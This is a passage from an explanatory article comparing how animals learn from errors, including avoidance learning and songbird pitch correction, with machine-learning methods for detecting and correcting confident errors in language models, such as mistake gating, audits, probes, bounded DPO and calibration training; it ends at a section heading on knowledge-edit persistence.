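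| Trial | Expectation before | Error | Learning rate | Expectation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.98 | −0.98 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The first failure barely changes the expectation but raises the learning rate about 25-fold, so the second failure halves the expectation. If a confidence gate hides the outcome whenever the expectation is above 0.95, the animal registers no error, so the learning rate stays at 0.02 and the expectation stays at 1 on every trial. A low learning rate is temporary if the animal still observes the outcome, but a gate that hides the outcome can preserve the false expectation permanently.

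People show part of this pattern. In two experiments in *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, more surprising outcomes, whether good or bad, increased the learning rate. But surprise is probably not the only influence. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* contrasts the Pearce–Hall theory with one by Nicholas Mackintosh, in which animals attend more to the cue that best predicts the outcome. Some newer models combine the two theories.

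### Confidence in dopamine signals

When an animal makes a decision, its expectation of a reward should depend on how sure it is of having chosen correctly. Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, tested this by training mice on a visual task. The choices fitted a model in which the predicted value of the chosen option is

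predicted value = confidence in the choice × learned value of the option

A mouse that is 95% confident in an option with a learned value of 1 predicts a reward of 0.95, and one that is 55% confident predicts 0.55. If both are wrong and get no reward, their prediction errors are −0.95 and −0.55, so the more confident mouse gets the larger error signal.

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which many researchers think carry prediction errors, tracked the predicted value before the outcome arrived. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did too. At this stage, only the prefrontal activity played a causal role in learning. The recordings therefore support the model's account of what mice expect, but they do not show that the early dopamine activity drives learning.

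The confidence interpretation is also disputed. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* argues that a simpler measure of stimulus difficulty could explain such results. In its recordings, dopamine activity was related to the strength of the sensory evidence only in particular types of trial or at particular moments. Under either interpretation, activity before the outcome cannot reveal a confident mistake, so the mouse still needs the reward, or its absence, to discover that it was wrong.

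### When avoidance hides the outcome

In the experiments described so far, the animal observes the outcome whatever it does. In avoidance learning, its own behaviour can keep it from observing the outcome. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, an experiment by Solomon, Kamin and Wynne (1953). Dogs learned to jump over a barrier when a buzzer sounded, because a shock followed if they stayed. The researchers then switched off the shock but continued to sound the buzzer. The dogs kept jumping and showed no sign of stopping over 200 test trials.

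This result was a problem for Orval Mowrer's theory, the leading one at the time. He held that the buzzer makes the animal afraid, and that jumping persists because it relieves the fear. If so, the fear should gradually fade once the buzzer no longer precedes a shock, and the jumping should stop too. The dogs also soon began to jump before bodily signs of fear could appear.

The Rescorla–Wagner formula offers another explanation if the jump counts as a cue. When a cue leads to an outcome alone but not in combination with a second cue, the second cue acquires a negative strength. During training, the buzzer led to a shock unless the animal jumped. In the simplest case, the buzzer therefore reaches a strength of 1 and the jump reaches −1.

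| After the shock is off | Expected shock | Actual shock | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog jumps | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog cannot jump | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Each time the dog jumps, it expects safety and gets it. This outcome fits the false belief that jumping prevents a shock just as well as it fits the truth that no shock was coming. The dog could learn which is right only by staying.

Experimenters can show an animal that the shock no longer comes by blocking its avoidance response. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats trained for either 8 or 20 days to reach a safe platform when a tone announced a shock. The researchers then blocked the platform with a transparent barrier and played the tone without shocks on four days. Both groups froze about equally at first, but the rats with 20 days of training lost much less of their fear and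 avoided more persistently afterwards. The researchers suggest that losing access to the platform made these rats anxious in general. Animals may therefore need to see the true outcome to correct a false belief, but seeing it may not be enough to correct the belief quickly.

Past avoidance does not always slow this learning. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* compared rats that could avoid shocks by moving onto a platform with yoked rats, whose shocks depended on what a partner did. Once the shocks stopped, both groups lost their fear to a similar extent in three experiments. The platform remained available in two of these, so the results count somewhat against the simplest account of the dogs. But a rat misses the outcome only if it stays on the platform throughout the tone, and some rats may have stepped off and learned that the floor was safe.

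Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reports that an avoidance response generally grows stronger at first if experimenters punish it with the same shock the animal learned to avoid. He cites a study by Carlsmith (1961) in which some rats learned to run from a shock and others from a loud horn. Rats stopped running sooner if the punishment was the stimulus they had not trained with. One plausible reason is that the original stimulus confirms that the place is dangerous, giving the animal more reason to run.

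Punishment worked far better when animals had another way to reach their goal. In an experiment by Whiting and Mowrer (1943), animals punished for using one route to food stopped using it, learned a new rewarded route, and never went back to the old one. Providing another route resembles giving a language model the right answer instead of only penalizing its wrong one.

### Mistaken beliefs about options that nobody tries

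Avoidance can preserve false beliefs even without fear. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, analysed learners that repeat choices that went well and drop those that went badly. Such learners become biased against new and risky options, because after a bad first experience they stop trying the option and miss evidence that could have corrected their impression. Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards would not sit on a cold one either.

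The effect follows from a simple rule for updating values. In the reinforcement learning model in *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty*, the value of a chosen option moves towards the outcome, while the value of an unchosen option stays the same.

Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, while option B gives 1 on seven tries out of ten and otherwise nothing, so B is worth 0.7 on average. A learner starts with an estimate of 0.6 for both, tries B first and gets nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for B falls to 0.3. It then switches to A, whose estimate stays above 0.3 as it settles towards 0.5, so the learner never tries B again. Three in ten learners give up on B after the first try, and more do so after later failures. Overrating a poor option is easier to correct, because the learner keeps choosing it and getting less than it expected.

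These are the closest parallels in animal and human learning to selective labelling, because the learner's current beliefs determine which outcomes it observes, just as a classifier's beliefs determine which labels it receives under uncertainty sampling. But the dogs and Denrell and March's learners avoid options with a low expected value, whereas uncertainty sampling skips answers the classifier is confident about, whether good or bad. The table assumes that some other option always looks better than one the learner believes to be poor.

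| Mistaken belief | Choosing by expected value | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Sure that a poor option is good | Finds the error | Misses it |
| Sure that a good option is poor | Misses it | Misses it |
| Unsure, but thinks a good option is probably poor | Misses it | Finds the error |
| Unsure, but thinks a poor option is probably good | Finds the error | Finds the error |

The dogs' belief is of the second kind, so either rule would preserve it. Uncertainty sampling does worse than ordinary trial and error in the first row. An animal that confidently expects food behind a door will open the door and find out, but uncertainty sampling would not request the label. Uncertainty sampling does better in the third row, because it looks for evidence about doubtful options that an animal would leave alone. Either learner can correct its mistakes by occasionally choosing at random.

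### How songbirds hear their own mistakes

Some animals generate an error signal without any reward or punishment. A young male zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult tutor and then practises alone until his song matches it. To improve, he needs a stored standard, usually called a template, to compare with what he hears himself sing.

Neural recordings from adult finches support this idea. Some neurons in the brain's auditory areas respond when experimenters distort the sound of a bird's song while he sings, but not when he sings undisturbed or hears a recording. *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* adds behavioural evidence. Researchers used bursts of noise to push the pitch of one syllable away from its usual value, then muted some birds. While muted, one bird recovered only about 27% of the difference from his original pitch. Full recovery required practice, which suggests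 that finches store the sound they are aiming for but need to sing to return to it.

A bird may still ignore an error that is too large. In *Vocal learning is constrained by the statistics of sensorimotor experience*, Sober and Brainard (2012) fitted six adult Bengalese finches with headphones that replaced the sound of their own voices with a version shifted up or down in pitch. Each shift lasted at least two weeks. A finch that heard himself too low could compensate by singing higher. Pitch is measured in cents, and 100 cents make a semitone.

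| Shift in cents | Final correction in cents | Share of the error corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.4 | 61% |
| 100 | 39.5 | 40% |
| 150 | 49.5 | 33% |
| 300 | 4.7 | 2% |

Sober and Brainard estimated the corrections from curves they fitted to the data. Physical limits cannot easily explain the result, because these finches can change their pitch by 150 cents or more. The smallest and largest shifts had only three experiments each, so their figures are less certain.

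Sober and Brainard argue that a very large mismatch is more likely to come from background noise or faulty hearing than from bad singing, so it makes sense to disregard it. They measured how far the pitches a bird heard after the shift overlapped with those it had normally produced:

overlap = ∫ r(x) r(x + Δ) dx / ∫ r(x)² dx

Here r(x) is the probability density of pitch x in normal song, and Δ is the shift. For a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 50 cents (an invented figure), the overlap is 0.78 for a 50-cent shift, 0.37 for 100 cents and practically zero for 300. The real birds corrected a share of the error roughly proportional to the overlap.

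In those birds, larger errors always overlapped less with what the bird normally sings, so either the size of the error or the lack of overlap could have been the cause. Kelly and Sober (2014), in *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics*, separated the two by testing younger birds, whose pitch varies more, so that the same shift overlaps more with their normal song.

| Shift in cents | Corrected by birds about 106 days old | Corrected by birds about 377 days old |
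|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 40% |
| 300 | 32% | 2% |

The young birds also corrected the 100-cent error more than three times as fast. Age could affect learning in other ways, but a model based on overlap predicted the differences between ages and between error sizes.

The finches' rule resembles Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which gives a label little weight if the model considers it unlikely. In this experiment, the bird was right to ignore the feedback, because the headphones played his song at the wrong pitch. If his song really had been 300 cents off, the same rule would have kept him from correcting it. Sober and Brainard also cite earlier work in which a series of small shifts produced more learning than a single large one, so feedback that a learner would reject all at once may work if it is introduced in stages.

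### What if the template is wrong?

*Correctness is its own reward*, a preprint from Duke University that the journal eLife has published with reviews, proposes how a finch could learn a template of its tutor's song. In its model, a brain circuit receives the sound of the tutor's song together with timing signals from an area that controls singing. The circuit's connections change until the timing signals cancel the sound they predict. When the bird later sings, the timing signals cancel most of the activity caused by sounds that match the tutor's song. The activity left by a mismatch can serve as an error signal.

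The researchers compared four versions of the circuit with recordings from adult finches, made while noise was played over half the repetitions of a syllable. The version that matched best learned through connections to and from inhibitory neurons, which suppress other neurons' activity. A simple reinforcement learning program then used the circuit's average activity as a penalty and learned to copy the tutor's syllables within 2,500 attempts. One of eLife's reviewers advised treating this step as a demonstration that the signal is sufficient, since the program is much simpler than a bird's brain.

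Nothing in the model checks whether the memorized song is good. When the researchers removed the memory of the tutor's song from the connections, the sound that produced the least error moved away from that song and towards silence. If the circuit had memorized a faulty song, a faithful copy should produce the least error, and the bird would have no internal reason to change it. The human error-related negativity has a similar limit, because it mainly appears when people slip despite already knowing the right response.

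Real finches seem to inherit some bias about how a song should sound, which lets each bird correct part of a faulty tutor's errors. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) gave young birds tutors that sang abnormally because they had grown up without hearing adult song. The pupils copied their tutors but shifted some features towards normal song. When these pupils became tutors, the next generation moved closer still, and the song approached the wild form within three or four generations.

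## How can training reach confident errors?

To correct a language model's confident errors, training needs an error signal that does not depend on the model's confidence. The signal can come from labels for every question, random checks of the model's answers, a directed search for errors, or disagreement with another source. Other methods change the training objective to make the model less confident in its errors. If its confidence in a wrong answer drops from 98% to 60%, the answer is still wrong, but a filter for uncertain outputs may now catch it.

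### Checking every answer and training only on mistakes

The most direct method is to check every answer and train on the wrong ones. Pache and van Rossum (2026) tested this on image classifiers in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*. Their method ignores confidence, so it trains the classifier on a wrong answer given with 0.98 confidence just as it does on one given with 0.55.

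In the simplest version, pure mistake gating, the network updates its weights only when it misclassifies an image. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, this quickly eliminated the training errors. But at low learning rates, the network could not reach the highest accuracy on new images, because it stopped learning from an image as soon as the image was barely on the right side of the decision boundary. Similarly, a language model trained this way would stop learning about Velmark's river once the right answer, the Orla, had a probability of 0.51 and the wrong answer, the Tesna, had 0.49. Greedy decoding would then give the right answer, but almost half of the sampled answers would still be wrong.

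Memorized mistake gating avoids this by storing one yes-or-no mark per image. The program sets the mark the first time the network gets the image wrong and never removes it. From then on, the network trains on that image every time it comes up, even after learning it. This version reached the higher accuracies and usually needed 50% to 80% fewer updates than standard training.

| Task | Starting point | Updates, as a share of standard training |
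|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sharp or blurred | Untrained network | About 20% |
| EMNIST, a larger set of the same kind | Untrained network | About 12% |
| CIFAR-10, colour photos in ten classes | Untrained network | No saving |
| CIFAR-10, adding three new classes | Trained on the other seven, early layers frozen | About 50% |

On CIFAR-10, the untrained network got almost every image wrong in the first passes, so almost every image received a mark. Fine-tuning a language model is more like the last row, because the model has already learned a lot. The saving still depends on how often the model answers correctly. The chat version of Mistral-7B got 58% of Huang and colleagues' questions wrong, so a first pass over them would skip fewer than half of the updates unless training on some questions also corrected others.

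In the MNIST experiments, training on some images corrected others. During a run of five passes, the network marked 7,190 images as mistakes and never trained on the other 52,810 or so. An untrained network misclassifies about 90% of digits, so most of the unmarked images must have started out wrong and become right through training on similar ones. In another run, Pache and van Rossum tested every image after every step. The images that the network never trained on switched from right to wrong an average of 34 times, compared with 216 times for the marked images, so training on other images had repeatedly corrected errors between the checks used to mark mistakes.

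This is the clearest evidence so far that training can correct errors it does not target, but it is weak evidence about confident errors. An untrained network's errors are close to random guesses, and all images of a 7 have much in common, whereas the river in Velmark is unrelated to the river in the next town. The method also left out an image only if the network classified it correctly every time it came up, while a confidence gate leaves out confident answers without checking whether they are correct.

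Training on an error does not always correct it. About 10% of the marked images were still wrong after five passes, and 18.2% became right and then wrong again. The closest counterparts to confident systematic errors are the images that the network got wrong in nearly every run. These switched between right and wrong less often than moderately hard images, probably because they stayed on the wrong side of the decision boundary most of the time.

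The main drawback of mistake gating is that it needs a correct label for every example. Fine-tuning datasets already contain these labels, but a language model has to write out an answer before a program can compare it with the reference, which takes much longer than classifying a digit. Mistake gating also works poorly with batching, the usual practice of combining many examples in one update. If 5% of answers are wrong, only 19% of batches of 32 contain no mistake, so few updates can be skipped. Pache and van Rossum suggest filling batches with mistakes only, but did not try this or test mistake gating on language models.

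### Random audits of confident answers

When labels are expensive, a developer can check a random sample of the answers above the confidence threshold. If a share e of those answers is wrong, the chance that n checks find no error is

P(no error found) = (1 − e)^n

| Share of confident answers that are wrong | Chance that 100 checks find none | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
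| 25% | Practically zero | 11 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 598 |

Checking 100 confident answers is enough to estimate the error rate for the chat version of Mistral-7B, whose confident answers are wrong about a quarter of the time. A sample of 100 would contain about 25 errors, which would put the true rate between roughly 17% and 34%. For a model with an error rate of 0.5%, a sample that size would probably contain no errors, so finding none would be weak evidence that the model makes none.

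An audit is much better for measuring confident errors than for correcting them. Those 25 errors are fewer than 2% of Mistral-7B's 1,366 confident errors, and finding each of the others by random checks takes about four labels. Training on the 25 helps with the others only if they share a cause, such as a faulty way of counting letters. Labels also have to be very accurate when errors are rare. If 0.5% of answers are wrong and the checkers mislabel 1% of answers, a thousand checks will flag about five real errors and ten right answers, so someone has to check the flagged answers again.

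The sample also has to be random. Huang and colleagues first used a pilot set of 2,000 questions that favoured well-known subjects. Confident errors made up 13.2% of all answers in the pilot but only 7.3% in the full set of 22,267. Their training method, described below, seemed to cut confident errors by 50% in the pilot, but it cut them by only 35% in the full set.

Random audits are useful because nobody has to guess in advance where the errors are. The formula gives the chance of missing them, and a small audit can also test whether a more targeted search has overlooked something.

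### Searching for unknown unknowns

A directed search tries to find more errors per label by predicting where they are. Han and colleagues divide earlier searches for unknown unknowns, the confident errors of image classifiers, into two kinds. In the first, an algorithm clusters similar inputs and spends more labels on clusters where it has already found errors. In the second, people look for inputs that will fool the classifier. For example, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost's "beat the machine" task paid people more for finding worse failures.

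Their own method compares how a classifier and people see the same images:

1. The classifier labels about 1,000 test images, and the program keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.65.
2. Five people describe each image in words.
3. For each image, the program lists the most similar images twice, once by the classifier's internal features and once by the words in the descriptions.
4. The 100 images whose two lists differ most go into the training set with labels taken from the descriptions, and the classifier trains again.

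The classifier had learned only birds, zebras and trains, but the test images also showed aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. When the search added only images from the three missing classes, accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth round. The same improvement took ten rounds when the search could add images from any class. Accuracy rose little after that, and by the end errors on the original three classes had risen from 2.8% to more than 5% of all predictions.

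The first few rounds also lowered the classifier's confidence in the errors that remained. At the start, its average confidence in wrong predictions on the missing classes was 0.785, higher than for its other errors. The difference had disappeared by the second round of the faster version and the ninth round of the slower one. Labeling some confident errors can therefore lower the classifier's confidence in others enough for uncertainty sampling to select them, so the two approaches may work well in sequence.

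But the saving in human effort is doubtful. The program took its descriptions from an existing set of captions, and a caption that mentions a giraffe already contains the label. In effect, Han and colleagues had labels for every test image and used the search to choose which images to train on. They argue that a search must examine every confident prediction, because errors can be scattered outside any group an algorithm finds. Withholding whole classes also makes the errors unusually easy to correct, since about 100 images per missing class were enough.

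An algorithm can also search without relying on confidence alone. Aljundi, Chumerin and Olmeda Reino, in *Identifying Wrongly Predicted Samples*, assume for a moment that the classifier's prediction is right, train on it briefly, and measure the loss on a small set of labelled examples. If the loss rises, the prediction was probably wrong. For a single small training step, the score is approximately

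score(x) ≈ −η ∇L(labelled set) · ∇L(x, predicted label)

where η is the step size. This is the spillover formula again, used here as a detector. Aljundi and colleagues report that it finds wrong predictions at a higher rate than earlier active-learning methods, particularly when some classes are rare.

However, the formula tends to rank confident errors below unsure ones. Training a model on its own answer produces a gradient of 0.02 when its confidence is 0.98, compared with 0.45 when its confidence is 0.55. Other things being equal, the confident error's score is therefore about 1/22 as high. The score is also near zero for an example unlike anything in the labelled set. Training a language model on "the Tesna" would hardly change its answers about other towns, so this test would probably miss the error.

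In *Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning*, Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) look for inputs that have low entropy but are far from the training data, which requires no labels. They tested this on 759 deliberately confusing photographs, of which their classifier recognized only about one in ten. Depending on the cut-offs, the method flagged between 56 and 122 of the photographs. Even the loosest setting missed more than four in five, though the classifier was probably unsure about some of them.

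In the same experiments, after 4,000 labels, the classifier trained by uncertainty sampling recognized 9.8% of the confusing photographs, compared with 11.8% for the one trained on randomly selected images. The difference is about 15 photographs, which is only weak evidence against uncertainty sampling.

Distance from the training data is harder to use with a language model, because its training data includes something about almost every subject. Huang and colleagues offer better clues. They found that confident errors were most common for moderately popular subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. In the 500 errors people checked by hand, 44% of the wrong answers were closely related to the right one, such as Ian Fleming for John le Carré. Another 32% were better-known examples of the same kind, such as Saskatoon, the largest city in Saskatchewan, for its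 capital, Regina. A developer could write questions likely to cause these confusions, for instance about provinces whose capital is not the largest city. This should find more errors per label than a random audit, but it will miss any kind of confusion that nobody has thought of.

### Disagreement with other models, rewordings and probes

Disagreement between models can also identify answers to check. If a second model names the Orla instead, the first model's answer needs a label, however confident it is. Disagreement does not show which answer is right. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment, automatically accepting the second model's predictions replaced more right answers with wrong ones than it corrected errors, so it is safer to use disagreement only to decide what to label.

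How well checking disagreements between two models works depends on how often they share the same wrong answer. Suppose a second model repeats 40% of Mistral-7B's 1,366 confident errors and disagrees with 30% of its 4,133 confident right answers (both percentages are invented). Checking every disagreement would then take about 2,060 labels and find 820 errors, or 2.5 labels per error, compared with four when checking at random. But the other 546 errors would look more reliable than before, because both models give the same answer. If the second model repeated 80% of the errors, finding each remaining one would take more than five labels.

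Models from different developers risk sharing errors because they are trained on much of the same text. Huang and colleagues attribute many confident errors to names that often appear together in that text, and a second model may well learn the same associations. The safest way to check an answer is therefore to use a source with different information, such as a database, a calculator or a person.

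Rewording the question can expose errors without a second model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, 62% of errors disappeared in at least one variant of the question, so a developer could detect many of them by asking in several ways. This takes up to thirty answers per question in each setting, and it misses errors that survive every variant. Supporters can reply that the extra answers are needed only to select training material, so users of the finished model do not wait for them.

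Probes use the model's hidden states instead of its answers. Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate confident errors from confident right answers, and for Mistral-7B the probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81, depending on the layer. On confident answers from the same model, agreement among ten samples scored 0.54 and final-layer entropy scored 0.69. The probe experiment used 2,000 confident errors, more than the paper reports for this model in its main tests, so it is unclear where all of them came from.

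An AUROC of 0.81 would be useful for choosing what to label. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags 10% of the right answers also flags 48% of the errors. For Mistral-7B, that means about 1,070 flagged answers, of which about 660 are wrong, so finding each error takes about 1.6 labels. However, more than half of the confident errors remain unflagged, and the probe has to be trained on labelled confident answers, which a random audit can supply.

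### Can a model avoid confident errors without more training?

Some defences leave the weights unchanged and act only when the model answers a question. They suit developers who cannot retrain a model, for instance because another company owns it. Huang and colleagues tested several on equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. They counted an error as removed if the model corrected it, hedged or declined to answer.

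| Defence | Mistral-7B: errors removed | Mistral-7B: right answers kept | Qwen3-8B: errors removed | Qwen3-8B: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100.0% |
| Prompt that allows "I do not know" | 7.8% | 97.2% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 6.8% | 99.2% | 6.0% | 99.3% |
| Declining when five samples disagree | 6.3% | 99.0% | 1.5% | 100.0% |
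| Subtracting an earlier layer's token scores | 6.2% | 99.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% |
| Declining when entropy is high | 8.3% | 97.7% | 7.7% | 98.3% |

They conclude that such defences remove at most 8.3% of confident errors when they keep at least 97% of the right answers. Some of the errors disappeared without any defence.

The result for Qwen3-8B shows why this requirement matters. When the prompt allowed it to say "I do not know", the model abandoned three quarters of its confident errors and a third of its right answers. At those rates, using the prompt on all its confident answers would remove about 1,320 errors and about 1,790 right answers. That is worthwhile if a confident error does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a missing answer, which is plausible in medicine but less so in a quiz. Results also vary greatly between models. Asking for a review made one Tülu 3 model abandon 98% of its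 right answers.

Even the right information in the prompt does not always correct a confident error. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a passage or database entry containing the answer, the model corrected more than half of 1,404 confident errors, but about 30% stayed wrong. A system that searches for sources before answering would therefore repeat some of its errors even if every search found the answer.

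### Capping the preference margin

Huang and colleagues prefer to stop confident errors from forming during training. Standard DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the better and the worse answer, however wide the gap already is. Their bounded version puts a ceiling M on it:

penalty = −ln σ(min(βΔ, M)), where M = M₀ e^(−γH / ln V)

As before, Δ measures how much training has widened the gap, and β is a fixed positive number. H is the entropy of the original model's first token, V is the size of the vocabulary, and M₀ and γ are constants, set to 3.8 and 1 in the main version. Once βΔ exceeds M, widening the gap further doesn't change the penalty, so the pair no longer affects the weights.

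The ceiling is lower when the original model was unsure. For Mistral-7B's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, it is 3.8 at zero entropy and about 2.85 at an entropy of 3, which corresponds to twenty equally likely tokens. Adjusting the ceiling this way seems to matter less than having one. In a test on 2,000 questions, the model made 140 confident errors before training, 153 after standard DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling, and 138 with the best adjustable ceiling.

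The headline result is that the bounded version of DPO produced 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard DPO, or 850 fewer, after eight passes through the preference data. Mistral-7B had 1,615 confident errors before the training, 2,409 after standard DPO, and 1,559 after the bounded version. Most of the difference, 794 errors, therefore comes from the increase under standard DPO, and only 56 is a net reduction from the starting point.

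After one pass, the bounded loss and standard DPO differed by only 2.4%, so the bounded loss is most useful for long training runs. After two passes, a Tülu 3 model trained with the bounded loss made 94 confident errors, compared with 132 for standard DPO. On Qwen3-8B, however, the bounded loss led to slightly more confident errors than standard DPO.

The bounded loss adds little computation and did not lower scores on the general benchmarks. It also makes the remaining errors easier to detect. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, the AUROC of final-layer entropy was 0.78 after bounded training and 0.62 after standard DPO. A developer who selects examples by uncertainty would benefit from this. But the method supplies no facts, so it mostly made the model less sure of its errors without correcting them.

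### Penalties that grow with confidence

A penalty can also target confident errors directly. Swapnil and colleagues' *GRPO++* scales the penalty for a wrong answer to the model's confidence. Whether this works depends on how the penalty is scaled, because reinforcement learning has little effect on an answer that is already almost certain.

Suppose the model answers "the Tesna" with confidence c, and a checking program marks the answer wrong. A fixed penalty of 1 lowers the Tesna's score in proportion to 1 − c. The next table compares the fixed penalty with two ways of scaling it.

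| Training signal | Downward push on the Tesna at 0.98 | At 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Penalty multiplied by c | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Penalty multiplied by c/(1 − c) | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Correct label | 0.98 | 0.55 |

Multiplying the penalty by the confidence, c, makes almost no difference when c is 0.98. Multiplying it by the odds, c/(1 − c), increases it 49-fold and reduces the model's confidence in the error as strongly as a correct label would.

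A label still raises the right answer's score more than the odds-scaled penalty does. If the Orla has a probability of 0.01 and the wrong rivers other than the Tesna have a total of 0.01, a label raises the Orla's score by 0.99. The penalty raises it by 0.49 and raises the scores of those other rivers by the same total amount. The penalty can replace the Tesna with the Orla when the Orla is the clear runner-up, but otherwise it may only replace one wrong river with another.

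GRPO training also has to apply the penalty after subtracting the group mean, or use a different baseline. Otherwise the penalty cancels out when all the samples name the Tesna with the same confidence.

With this approach, the checking program only has to recognize wrong answers, not supply the right ones. This is helpful for tasks such as programming, where a failed test exposes an error without showing how to fix it. But if the program wrongly rejects a right answer that has a probability of 0.98, the odds-scaled penalty pushes that answer down as hard as it would an equally probable wrong one.

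### Training a model to state its confidence accurately

Calibration training aims to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy. One way is to penalize the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called the Brier score. If the model is right with probability p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

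which is smallest when q equals p. A model that is right 75% of the time has an average penalty of 0.24 if it always states 98%, and 0.19 if it states 75%. The score therefore rewards honest confidence, but a model that cannot tell its errors from its right answers can only lower its confidence in all of them.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used supervised fine-tuning instead. They sampled several answers to each question, took the most common one, and looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were right. They then trained the model to give the most common answer and to state that accuracy as its confidence. For GPT-4.1-mini, this lowered expected calibration error by 0.57 on new questions of the kinds it had trained on. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose by 0.17,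 while its accuracy did not change significantly. The gains were smaller in areas it had not trained on, such as medicine and law.

Accuracy could hardly have improved much, because the training answers came from the model itself. If all the samples wrongly name the Tesna, and 80% of unanimous answers are right, the model is trained to answer "the Tesna" with about 80% confidence. That is better calibrated than 98%, but correct unanimous answers get the same confidence, so the training repeats the error and does not teach the model to be less confident in it than in those correct answers.

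*Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar procedure but uses labels to decide which answers to train on. It includes the right answers and limits the number of wrong ones, since training on wrong answers can reduce accuracy. Each answer comes with one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The table compares the trained models with the original ones, which stated their confidence when asked.

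| Model and test | AUROC, original | AUROC, trained | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.59 | 0.69 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3B, MMLU | 0.55 | 0.74 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA (social situations) | 0.54 | 0.63 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3B, SocialIQA | 0.55 | 0.78 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

Stated confidence became a better guide in every case, but accuracy fell by between 1 and 8 points. The preparation also takes a lot of data and computation, with 20,000 labelled questions and 100 sampled answers to each, or two million answers per dataset. Hager and colleagues point out that it is needed only once. The trained model states its confidence in a few extra words, whereas measuring semantic entropy takes about twenty samples for every new question.

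Of the trained models' highest-confidence answers, 17% to 24% were still wrong, compared with 26% to 36% for the original models. The labels also could not supply missing facts, because all the training answers came from the model's own samples. If all 100 samples wrongly named the Tesna, the training data could not include the right answer.

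## Does a corrected confident error stay corrected?

Training can usually get a model to give a new answer to the question it was trained on. Whether the correction carries over to related questions and survives later training depends more on how the model learned it than on how large the initial error was.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that replace a right answer with a false one. Researchers do this so that they know which answer the model favoured before, and so that little else in its training data supports the new one. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) argues that the results also matter for true updates, because a model cannot distinguish true updates from false ones when they contradict its knowledge. But a true correction, unlike a false one, should fit the other facts a model has learned, so real corrections may hold better than these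 experiments suggest.

### Does the model adopt the new answer?

Language models take longer to learn contradictions than new information. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, trained GPT models released between 2019 and 2021 on facts about invented people, such as a Sylvan Myrthil whose mother tongue is Sylvan, and on statements that contradicted facts from earlier training. With full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictions as to learn the new facts.

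Knowledge editing is a faster alternative that changes single facts. ROME, a method from 2022, makes a small change to the weights of one layer that matters for recalling the fact. MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend this to thousands of facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts until every edit succeeded, and with ROME the new answers had an average probability above 99%. They chose facts that the model "confidently" knew, which they defined as the right answer leading the next by at least 0.1. The right answers had an average probability of 0.41, far below the cut-offs for confident errors in earlier sections.

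A model can give the new answer while other measurements still favour the old one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events, one at a time, after checking that the original model strongly preferred the true version. Every fine-tuned model gave the false answer to new questions about the event. They then used a probe of the hidden states to measure what they call surviving belief:

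surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. A positive value means the probe still rates the old fact as more true than the new one, and some models had clearly positive values. In related experiments on mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, models wrote wrong answers in free text but assigned higher probability to the right answers in multiple-choice questions. Asking the original question again is therefore a weak test of a correction.

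Edited models can also retain the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a sparse mask, which switches off a few of a model's components, brought back original answers after editing. A mask trained on a small set of edits also worked on edits outside that set. The paper concludes that this kind of editing suppresses the original facts but does not erase them.

### Does the correction reach rewordings and implied facts?

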